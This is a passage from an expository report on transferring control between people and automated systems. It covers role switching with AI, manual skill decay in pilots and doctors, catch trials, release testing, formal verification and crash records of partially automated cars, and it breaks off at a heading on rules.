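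*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) examines the moment of switching in chess, rather than with a browser or coding agent. On every turn, each of the 21 players either chose which type of piece to move and let a chess program choose the move, or let the program choose the type of piece and then chose the move. The expected error in the move was 28.8% higher on turns when the player switched roles than on turns when the player kept the same role.

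Switching may not have caused the errors. Players looked around the board more before they switched, which could mean they were already unsure what to do. Nargund and colleagues found no significant difference in one measure of how critical the position was beforehand, but that measure may miss other kinds of difficulty. The players' comments suggest one way a switch could hurt. They could tell the program to move a knight but not why, so it had to continue without the plan behind the move. A user who takes over from an agent for one step can avoid this by explaining her intention in a sentence when she hands control back.

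Longer tasks give more occasions for such transfers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had still needed human intervention. The figure is OpenAI's own and doesn't measure how well the agent carried on afterwards, which matters more as interventions accumulate. If an agent has a 2% chance at each hand-back of misunderstanding what changed, a task with five interventions has nearly a 10% chance of at least one misunderstanding.

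## Keeping manual skill through planned manual work

A person who takes over from a machine only when it needs help gets little practice at the job. A designer can give her more by scheduling periods of manual work, when she does a task the machine could have kept doing. Supporters claim that she will then monitor the machine better, understand the situation better and keep her manual skill. These claims need separate evidence because they concern different lengths of time. Ten minutes at the controls might improve her monitoring for the rest of the hour without affecting how well she steers a year later.

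### Monitoring after a period of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation to test the claim about monitoring. In three 30-minute sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engine task, and they had to notice when the automation failed. In one group, everyone did the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only participants whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did so. For the control groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

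All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had taken back the engine task detected significantly more. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a related study that suggests how much room there was for improvement. People who did the engine task by hand detected 70% of the malfunctions, while people who monitored the automation detected less than 40%. Even pilots detected less than 60%.

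The 1996 experiment measured monitoring, not skill. Participants worked for only 90 minutes, which is too short for anyone to forget how to deal with an engine fault, and nobody was retested months later.

It also leaves open why the manual period helped. Doing the task may have reminded people what a fault looks like, but any change in the routine might have had a similar effect. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues reported an experiment in which the automation's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between about 56% and 88% every ten minutes. When reliability alternated, people soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, far more than when reliability was constant. They did this without taking the task back, so changes in a machine's behaviour may be enough to keep people checking.

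A follow-up experiment, published in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, eds., 1999), shows that the timing of manual work matters. Twenty-four pilots each flew a simulated hour in which steering was hard for the first and last 20 minutes and easy in between. Eight had automatic help with altitude during the hard periods and took back the engine task for ten minutes during the easy one. Another eight had the help and the manual work at the opposite times, and the remaining eight had neither.

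The pilots who did the manual work in the easy period detected far more engine automation failures than the other two groups. Their advantage lasted into the final 20 minutes, when the engine task was automated again. The pilots with the opposite timing did no better than those who had neither help nor manual work.

The lasting advantage may not have come from the manual work alone, because the same pilots also had help with altitude in the final 20 minutes, which left them more attention for the engines. But the poor result with the opposite timing suggests that giving people extra manual work when they are already busy may not help.

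### Noticing failures while in control

People might also notice problems sooner while they are doing the task themselves, but the experimental evidence is mixed. In the laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel mentioned earlier, people tracking a moving target noticed problems sooner under manual control. Gawron reports that Ephrath and Curry found the opposite with 15 professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The pilots took longer to detect failures in the part of the flying they were doing by hand, and those were the only failures they missed altogether.

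William Rouse suggested that manual control helps if the controls give the person clues to the failure and the work leaves enough attention to use them. Otherwise, it only adds to the workload. This would explain both results, because tracking a target is simple and the feel of the joystick is informative, whereas landing an airliner blind takes most of a pilot's attention.

A recent experiment fits this explanation fairly well. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested 20 professional pilots on two faults that developed gradually in a simulated light aircraft. Each pilot faced each fault once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on.

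| | Flying by hand | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the failing engine | 20.8 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Average time to notice the build-up of ice | 69.8 seconds | 77.7 seconds |
| Pilots who noticed the ice only as the aircraft began to stall | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Manual flying made no difference to how soon pilots noticed the failing engine, which showed up on the instruments. They noticed the ice, which showed up only in how the aircraft handled, slightly sooner when flying by hand, though the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). The two pilots who noticed the ice late while flying by hand seem to have corrected for it without realising.

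With the autopilot on, the control column moved as the autopilot compensated for the ice. Pilots with their hands on the column noticed the problem an average of 23 seconds earlier than the others. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so those with their hands on it may have been more attentive to begin with. Resting a hand on a control that moves with the machine is much easier than taking over, and it may have helped more with this fault.

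### Keeping the mind on the task

The best evidence that manual work improves people's grasp of the situation comes from what they think about while doing it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they had been thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they moved the controls themselves but followed the computer's steering instructions, and 7% when they worked from the basic instruments.

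A pilot who is thinking about the flight is more likely to know what is going on, but the researchers measured where the pilots' attention went, not what the pilots understood. They also did not test whether the pilots' minds wandered less after the autopilot came back on, so this benefit may last only as long as the manual work does.

### How fast unused skills decay

In hand-overs, retained skill matters most because the person may need the skill long after she last used it. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from experiments that tested people straight after training and again after a period without practice, and expressed the loss in standard deviations. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person performs about as well as someone who was in the bottom sixth of the group at the end of training.

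| Time without practice | Results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | Almost none |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues conclude that longer gaps cause greater losses, reporting a correlation of −0.51 between the length of the gap and the change in performance. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the first row. Across the other seven rows, it is about −0.07. Unused skills clearly decay, but these averages are almost no help in judging whether a month's gap is worse than a week's. Different experiments tested different tasks after different gaps, and the differences between tasks probably hide the effect of time.

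*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger analysis, covering 457 reports on skills that involve movement, and it treats time without practice as continuous. People who stopped practising had lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. If accuracy declines steadily, a tenth of the gain is gone in about 40 days, so someone who wants to stay close to their best would need to practise roughly once a month.

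That figure is only a starting point. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a third meta-analysis, covers only training relevant to workplaces. It found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. People who have trained well beyond basic competence also tend to keep their skills longer. A review by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes an experiment in which practising a whole tracking task during the gap helped people who had trained for up to five days but made no difference after ten days of training. An airline captain has trained for far longer, so the rates from short laboratory courses probably exaggerate how fast she would lose her basic handling skills.

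Skill loss also depends on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive ones, such as solving problems and making decisions. Planned manual work that practises only physical skills may therefore leave out the skills that decay faster.

### What happens to airline pilots

Airline pilots are the best-studied group of professionals who work mostly through automation. They fly often but spend little of that time flying by hand. In an older experiment, which Casner and colleagues take as their starting point, Mengelkoch and others trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

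Casner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 16 working pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours. To test hand skills, they had the pilots follow a programmed route with different amounts of automation. During the arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot on, 23% when flying by hand with the computer's steering instructions, and 15% when flying by hand without them. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers judged the pilots' hand skills to be mostly intact.

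To test cognitive skills, the researchers took away the navigation computer and secretly switched off the warnings for failed instruments. The pilots now had more frequent and more serious problems. In five of 32 cases they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet, and the average error in those five was nearly 4,700 feet. When they had flown the programmed route by hand, such errors averaged less than 1,000 feet. An error of 4,700 feet looks more like a forgotten step than clumsy handling. Pilots whose minds had wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks.

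In a questionnaire, 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, though only two also switched off the steering instructions. None said they ever practised navigating without the computer. Their hand skills may have lasted better because such skills are durable, or because the pilots still used them. The study also had no group of pilots who had worked without automation, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost.

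Other studies did find weaker manual flying skills in pilots who had practised less. *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010) found that pilots' control movements were related to how much they had flown by hand very recently. Measuring control movements can reveal changes too small to push the aircraft off its path.

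*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) compared short-haul pilots, who land several times a week, with long-haul pilots, who may land only a few times a month. The 126 pilots, chosen at random, flew a simulated approach by hand using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. *Stirring the Pot*, a further analysis of pilots' control movements, also links fine handling skill to recent practice, especially on long-haul fleets. The earlier *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) likewise links this skill to recent practice, based on 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice.

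These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues. A 747 pilot may stay within 10 knots and 300 feet, which is good enough for most purposes, and still fly less precisely than she once did. The studies of long-haul pilots used finer measures and many more people, so they could detect a smaller loss. But the pilots were not assigned to their fleets at random, and long-haul and short-haul crews may differ in age, fatigue and the aircraft they fly.

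Pilots may not notice their manual skill declining. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* reports a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but on every manoeuvre their flying was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate in the United States. An employer therefore can't rely on asking people whether they need practice.

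### Doctors and programmers who work with AI

Similar worries exist in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it.

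The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This was a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational comparison of two periods, and other things changed between them besides the software. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed to this increase and suggested that a heavier workload could explain the result. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

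Even if the software caused the drop, skill decay is an unlikely explanation. The doctors were experienced, and they still did 47% of their examinations without the software. At the rates measured in the meta-analyses, an expert should lose very little skill from three months of less frequent practice. The doctors may instead have fallen into the habit of waiting for the software to mark a spot, and searched less actively when it was off. In that case, alternating between assisted and unassisted work did not protect them, which is some evidence against the idea that regular manual work is enough.

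Controlled experiments with programmers have tested whether people acquire a skill in the first place, rather than whether they keep it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half with help from an AI assistant. In a later test without the assistant, those who had used it scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. The assistant had not made them significantly faster. Programmers who asked it for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so the difference may have other causes.

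Experiments from 2025 on other kinds of work support the same conclusion. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) describes a field experiment by Bastani and others in which unrestricted access to AI improved students' results in mathematics but left them worse at working alone once it was removed. A version that teachers helped design, which limited how much it gave away, largely avoided this harm. The paper also cites four experiments with 3,562 participants in which AI improved professional writing and similar output, but the gains did not consistently carry over to later work done alone.

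Trifonov and Levit distinguish never learning a skill from losing one. The programmers had no skill with the library to lose, so the results are weak evidence of how a year of using an AI agent would affect an experienced programmer. But they are a good reason to have newcomers do the work themselves before they share it with a machine. Bainbridge's worry about the generation that had never run a manual plant was also about skills never learned.

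### What live practice costs

Practice during real work exposes the system to the person's mistakes. In the earlier invented example, the machine fails once in 1,000 hours and a person does the job for 10% of the time. Suppose that the machine also needs help once in 500 hours, and that regular practice cuts the share of takeovers that fail from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50. The practice then prevents

(1/500) × (1/10 − 1/50) = 0.00016 failures an hour

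or 160 in a million hours. (This slightly overstates the benefit, because the machine can't need help while the person has control.)

In the same example, giving the person 10% of the hours adds 0.000025 failures an hour if she fails once in 800 hours, so the practice is worth having. If she fails once in 100 hours, it adds 0.0009 failures an hour and does far more harm than good. At this 10% share, the harm equals the benefit when she fails about once in 385 hours, or 2.6 times as often as the machine.

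The hand-overs also add failures. At the earlier risk of 1 failure in 2,000 hand-overs, one-hour periods of manual work add 50 failures per million hours. Ten-minute periods add 300, which is more than the practice prevents. A few long periods are therefore better than many short ones, provided they give as much benefit.

Simulator practice avoids these drawbacks but may help less because it doesn't fully match the real job. In the table, we assume it is half as effective as live practice.

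| Failures in a million hours | Live practice, person fails once in 800 hours | Live practice, person fails once in 100 hours | Simulator practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented by better takeovers | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Caused while she has control | 25 | 900 | 0 |
| Caused by hand-overs, in one-hour periods | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Overall change | 85 fewer | 790 more | 80 fewer |

Live practice is only slightly better for the well-matched person than a simulator that is half as good. If a person fails ten times as often as the machine, only the simulator is safe, unless she needs very little practice. If 1% of the hours gave the same benefit, her mistakes would cause 90 failures instead of 900, and live practice in one-hour periods would be worthwhile.

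The case for practising in live work weakens as the machine improves, at the same time as the person's other opportunities to practise disappear. If a better machine needs help only once in 5,000 hours, practice prevents 16 failures in a million hours instead of 160, which is fewer than even the 25 that the well-matched person causes. Her disadvantage would also grow if the machine itself failed less often.

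### Live work, simulators and thinking ahead of the machine

Live practice makes sense when the person is nearly as good as the machine in the current conditions and there is time to correct a mistake. The designer can choose when and where practice happens to meet these requirements. An officer who would be dangerous in a crowded harbour may be almost as safe as the machine in open water on a clear day, so she can practise there with little added risk. Quiet periods are also preferable because, in the follow-up experiment on timing, manual work helped monitoring only when the pilots had attention to spare.

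Manual work in easy conditions maintains ordinary handling skills, but people are unlikely to have to take over from the machine on a clear day in open water. Practice for rare and dangerous situations belongs in a simulator, where an instructor can simulate a sensor failure in a storm without risking a ship. People who are much worse than the machine should also practice in a simulator, at least until they improve.

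The simulator should closely resemble the job. Arthur and colleagues found that people tested in the same setting as their training lost 0.94 standard deviations on average, while those tested in a different setting lost 2.07. Only four results came from different settings, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Still, the finding suggests that skill practised on a desktop program may not fully carry over to a ship's bridge. The tasks a person does in the simulator probably matter more than how the equipment looks.

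Cognitive skills can often be practised without transferring control. When an airliner's computer works out where to begin the descent, the crew are supposed to check it with their own rough calculation. If a pilot makes that calculation before she looks at the computer's answer, she practises the skill while the machine keeps flying the aircraft. Similarly, a doctor could examine a scan before the software marks it, or a programmer could write down her diagnosis of a bug before asking an agent. This takes time, but the person's mistakes do no harm if somebody compares the two answers before acting on either.

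Some evidence suggests that taking part in the reasoning helps. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults on a simulated ship. Some used a system that diagnosed the fault automatically, and others used one that gave the same advice but required them to enter readings themselves. Students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. After the help was removed, those who had entered the readings approached problems in a more orderly way. The experiment does not show how long this lasted.

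Trifonov and Levit propose a general version of this idea, called developmental function allocation. A designer would decide in advance which skills the person must keep, protect the parts of the task that exercise them, and later test what the person can do alone. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, but it corrects an omission in the break-even conditions for transfers. Those conditions compare the failure rates of person and machine today, and leave out how today's allocation affects the person's failure rate next year.

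### What aviation authorities recommend

Aviation guidance similarly combines live and simulator practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, such as when workload is low. Its European counterpart published similar advice that year. The FAA's 2022 advisory circular on flightpath management is more detailed and recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly manually in ordinary operations as well as in training. These documents are advisory and leave each airline to decide how much manual flying is enough.

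Since 2019, US airlines have had to use simulators to train pilots to fly by hand at low speed and after losing reliable airspeed readings, and to recover from a full stall. The crew of Air France 447 needed these skills in 2009, and airlines cannot safely teach them on passenger flights.

Rules about how recently a pilot must have flown also reflect the difference between hand skills and cognitive skills. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot in the United States could go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly alone in good visibility. For flying on instruments, which depends more on procedures and keeping track of position, the limit was six months. But a long-haul pilot can meet these rules while the automation does most of the flying, because they are based on counts of flights and approaches.

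Given the evidence, the guidance pays too little attention to navigating, calculating and diagnosing faults without a computer. When an airline tells its pilots to switch off the autopilot on a clear day, they practise the skills that Casner's pilots had mostly kept. A better programme would sometimes also have one pilot plan the descent or work out the aircraft's position unaided, while the other checks the result against the computer.

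### Whether dynamic allocation preserves skill

In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues listed maintaining skill among the expected advantages of adaptive automation, but added that evidence for the approach was still lacking. Their experiments tested transfers every ten minutes. They left open what would happen if a function stayed automated for a long time and then returned briefly to the person.

No published study appears to have shown that dynamic allocation itself preserves manual skill over months. The experiments on transfers lasted from minutes to a few days. The studies of pilots covered years of work, but they compared pilots whose jobs happened to give them different amounts of practice. Their results make it likely that regular manual work helps, but give little evidence of how much is needed or whether ordinary transfers during the job provide enough.

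Transfers of control that follow the needs of the moment may provide very little manual practice. If a trigger hands control to the officer only when the machine is struggling, a more reliable machine gives her less practice, and all of it comes in difficult conditions. In an adaptable scheme, she chooses when to take over, so she gets practice only if she wants it. Only two of the 16 pilots in Casner's study said they ever switched off all the automatic help to keep in practice. Practice therefore has to be scheduled for its own sake, and Bainbridge suggested including some hands-on control in every shift.

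An airline or a shipping company could test fairly cheaply whether planned manual work maintains skill. It would randomly assign crews to scheduled manual work, extra simulator sessions or their usual routine, then test everyone without automation at the start, after six months and after a year. The tests would need to cover diagnosis and navigation as well as handling, and include an unexpected takeover.

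## Testing the arrangement and watching it in use

After settling the functions, triggers and steps of each transfer, a designer still has to show that they work together. On the invented ship, the hand-over will fail if the alarm sounds on the bridge while the officer is in the chart room, even if the machine detects its limits reliably and she takes over well in a simulator.

### What to show before release

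The competence tests described earlier measure the person and the machine on one function at a time. A release test runs the whole arrangement to find ways transfers go wrong.

| What to test | How to run the test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | Follow each hand-over and hand-back until control is steady, and have the person change something before a hand-back | A machine that resumes an outdated plan |
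| Long uneventful periods | Make one unannounced request after an hour or more in which nothing happens | Slow or confused takeovers that short sessions hide |
| Ordinary users | Recruit people like the eventual users and give them only the training those users will get | Mistakes that professional testers don't make |
| Missed requests | Have the person do nothing, or start to respond and then stop | A machine that gives up control anyway |
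| Simultaneous faults | Introduce a second fault with the request or a few seconds after it | A warning or fallback that depends on the failed part |

After one request to take control, a participant will expect another, so a test with a long quiet period yields only one good result per person. The participants should include people who are tired, easily distracted or unlikely to read the manual. Researchers can study drunk drivers in a simulator but should never put them on a public road for a test. They can also have a sober actor stare at a phone in a real car on a test track to test whether the car detects the distraction.

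How a machine handles a missed request is easy to test because the test doesn't require a surprised participant. A tester sits still and lets the machine reach its fallback, in every situation where it might need one. She should also touch the controls and let go, because a machine that treats a touch as a takeover may then leave nobody in control.

Combinations of faults are harder to cover. A system with 20 possible faults has 190 possible pairs, and the effect of each pair may depend on the timing. Faults that share a cause are a sensible place to start. On Air France 447, the blocked speed probes disabled several automatic functions at once, so testing each loss separately would have missed the difficulty the pilots faced.

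Designers can test early versions on simple software before building anything expensive. In *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, the experimenter can set how reliably the automation performs each task and can force a transfer of control to the automation that the operator cannot reverse until the automation allows it. People who aren't pilots can learn the tasks easily, which makes the software useful for comparing designs, but designers can't use it to find out how often a ship's officers would fail.

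### Formal verification against a model of the operator

Even a large test programme covers only a few of the sequences of actions that a person and a machine might take. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every sequence that a model allows. Engineers have long used it for machines, but checking a change in the level of automation also requires a model of the person.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) built such a model for a driver following another car. They started from an existing computer simulation of how a driver perceives, decides and acts. A learning algorithm gave the simulated driver sequences of readings of the time gap to the car ahead and recorded the acceleration chosen each time. From these records it built a simpler model, which it tested on random sequences and corrected whenever the output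 differed from the simulation's. They divided the time gap into four levels, and the finished model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each level in each state.

The researchers then treated driving as a game between the controller and everything it doesn't control, including the modelled driver, the car ahead and sensor errors. The controller can leave the driver alone, prompt her to look again, or override her and brake. A program called UPPAAL found a strategy that keeps the controller from losing, no matter what the other side does.

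A failed search would also have been useful, because the designer would have learned that the machine needed either more information about the driver, such as where she is looking, or more power to act. Learning this before building a prototype could save a lot of work. The designer could also turn any losing sequence into a simulator test for real drivers.

The guarantee holds only for the modelled driver, who always responds in the same way to the same sequence of readings. Random checks may also have missed rare behaviour in the original simulation. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running the controller against the full simulation and using any failures to improve the model, but they had not yet done this, and they tested nothing on real people. They also proved only that the following car never passes the leading car before the destination, which is a weaker condition than keeping a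 safe distance. Checking a design against such a predictable driver can show that it needs changing, but can't replace testing it with people.

### Inserting failures on purpose

A reliable machine rarely fails in service, so its owner has little chance to find out whether the person would notice a failure. Zerilli and colleagues discuss catch trials, which test this. The system presents a false output, records whether the person notices, then withdraws the output and tells her it was a test. Airports already do something similar when software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

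*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides evidence that experiencing an automated aid's failure changes how people check it. In the second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and offered to repair them. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

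| Result | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the final wrong diagnosis, after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Followed the final wrong diagnosis, after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Share of the necessary readings checked, in the groups with 20 correct diagnoses | 92.0% | 97.4% |

Overall, 20.4% of the students without an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those with one. The difference is only just significant (*p* = 0.049 on an exact test, which suits small samples), and most of it comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses over about two hours, the two groups barely differed, so one failure may not protect people for long. But the checking done by students who had experienced a failure stayed close to complete throughout the session, even as their trust in the aid recovered.

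The experiment also shows why an employer can't rely on a log of what people looked at. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it, but four of these five could not correctly report what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A catch trial can detect it because such a trial tests whether the person notices the error.

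Catch trials make a dependable system less reliable "by stealth", as Zerilli and colleagues put it, and how serious this is depends on what happens to an inserted failure that nobody notices. Let *r* be the machine's real error rate and *i* the rate at which the designer inserts errors. Let *s*₀ be the share of errors the person misses without catch trials and *s*₁ the share she misses with them. If a missed inserted error has a chance *b* of doing harm, and every missed real error does harm, the trials reduce harm overall only if

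*r* × (*s*₀ − *s*₁) > *i* × *s*₁ × *b*

Suppose that the machine makes an error in 1 case out of 1,000, the designer inserts an error in 1 out of 100, and people miss the same shares of errors as in the experiment. In 100,000 cases, the trials prevent the person from missing about 16 of the machine's 100 errors, but the person misses about 45 of the 1,000 inserted ones. If the software fails to withdraw 1 in 100 of those 45, the trials cause about half an error's worth of harm and are clearly worthwhile. If it withdraws none, the trials do nearly three times as much harm as they prevent.

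If a machine makes only one error in 100,000 cases, the trials would prevent just 0.16 missed errors, too few to justify even the small amount of harm from failed withdrawals. A designer can insert errors less often for a very reliable machine, but people may then go back to checking less.

Catch trials therefore suit office decisions, which somebody can hold back until the test is over, but not steering, because a swerve can't be undone. A car could instead make a practice request on an empty, straight road, or drivers could experience failures in a simulator. Manzey and colleagues suggest that training should include failures.

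An employer can avoid testing staff in secret by telling them that the system sometimes inserts errors, without saying when. Staff must then treat every apparent failure as real, because someone who assumes that an alarm is only a test may ignore a real failure.

### What to measure in service

Release tests can't reproduce years of use, so the owner has to keep measuring how well transfers work.

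| Measure | How to count it | What needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | Separately for each situation | A rise may come from bad weather and not from a worse machine |
| Missed and late takeovers | As a share of requests | Requests that end in a safe stop count as missed |
| Quality of control after transfer | Course errors, harsh braking or near misses in the first minute | The right comparison is the same person's ordinary manual work |
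| Unprompted interventions | Every takeover without a request, with a judgement of whether it helped | Somebody has to work out what the machine would have done |
| Manual hours per person | Hours in control of each function | An average can hide people who never practise |

An unprompted intervention is hard to interpret from the log alone. An officer who changes course without being asked to by the machine may have prevented a collision, or she may have been impatient with a machine that was about to turn anyway. The shipping company can replay the recorded traffic in a simulator with the machine left in control. If many interventions made things worse, she probably needs a clearer display of what the machine is about to do.

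The log of requests also leaves out failures that the machine doesn't detect, because it makes no request when they happen. So the company has to search its ships' recorded movements for all near misses, including those without a request.

### Recognising and closing a widening gap

Each measure can look reassuring on its own even when the measures together show that the person is falling behind the machine. The figures below describe an invented fleet whose machines improve during the year.

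| Measure | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in operation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Requests to take over | 2,000 | 500 |
| Missed or late takeovers | 80 | 60 |
| Missed or late takeovers, as a share of requests | 4% | 12% |
| Manual hours per officer each month | 6 | 2 |
| Unprompted interventions that helped | 60% | 35% |

A manager who watches only the number of missed or late takeovers will see it fall from 80 to 60, even though an officer is now three times as likely to respond late, or not at all, when she needs to take over from the machine. She also gets a third as much practice as before and is worse at judging when to step in. Together, these changes are the sign of a widening competence gap.

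Another possible explanation is that the new machine handles the easy cases by itself, so only hard ones lead to requests and the officers look worse even though they haven't changed. To find out, the company can give a random sample of officers the same set of simulated hand-overs every quarter. Steady results mean the requests have become harder, while declining results mean the officers have lost skill or attention.

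Retraining makes sense when officers have lost skill that practice can restore. It is less promising if they are complacent, and it can't help if the time budget is too short for anyone.

In that case, the company can narrow the conditions in which the machine works. If the machine no longer operates in crowded water, the officer takes over at a planned point before the ship gets there, with time to prepare. She also gets more manual hours, but this increases the risk if the machine was better than her in crowded water.

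The remaining option is to require the machine to reach a safe state without the officer. Suppose half of the missed or late takeovers in the fourth quarter end in an accident, so that 6% of all requests do. If stopping the ship goes wrong only 2% of the time, the machine should stop the ship. Before release, the company should decide which figures will lead to each remedy, since it will be reluctant to restrict a popular machine later.

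### The road record of drivers as a fallback

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over whenever necessary. US investigators have repeatedly found that drivers did not do this. After a Tesla hit a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the driver had relied too heavily on the automation and was probably playing a game on his phone.

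The most recent investigation is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Three people died. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered to avoid the vehicles.

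The NTSB found that over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. The driver in Philadelphia was also drunk, speeding and probably distracted by a phone. But the investigators also criticised the design, because the car's driver monitoring missed glances away from the road. According to Collision Repair Mag, drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

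That reply may be correct, and it shows why searching for defects isn't enough. A system can work as its maker intended and still depend on a driver who isn't watching. Retraining won't reach every owner who drinks or uses a phone, so it is more realistic to restrict where and how fast the system works, and to make the car slow down and stop if its driver stops paying attention.

Data from the US vehicle safety regulator show a similar problem on a larger scale. In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that closed in April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 956 reported crashes and judged 467 of them relevant.

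| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The car hit something in front of it when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or lessen the impact | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

In the 111 crashes, the driver probably didn't notice the hand-over, much like the pilot in San Francisco who took back control of the speed without realising. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with stronger warnings. NHTSA opened a new investigation four months later, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

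These numbers cannot show whether partial automation is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving, because they don't include the distance driven in comparable conditions. They are probably also incomplete. In a letter to the Transportation Secretary, the NTSB (2026) criticised the lack of a federal requirement for these cars to record crash data and said manufacturers did not know enough about which crashes they had to report. Without such records, nobody can calculate most of the measures an owner should watch in service.

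### What carmakers did with conditional automation

A conditionally automated car lets the driver look away from the road, but she must still take over on request. Carmakers introduced these cars cautiously. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later gained approval for 95 km/h.

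Some manufacturers have since pulled back. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved its system because of costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026 and shifted its focus to a system the driver must supervise. General Motors, however, has announced a car for 2028 that will let drivers look away from the road.

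Manufacturers gave mainly commercial reasons for returning to supervised systems, so those reasons are not evidence that hand-overs in these cars were dangerous. The cars were few and worked in narrow conditions, and their makers have published little about how often drivers missed a request to take over. But with supervised systems, the driver again has to watch a machine that usually works, a task Bainbridge thought people could not keep up.

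### What the rules require of the person

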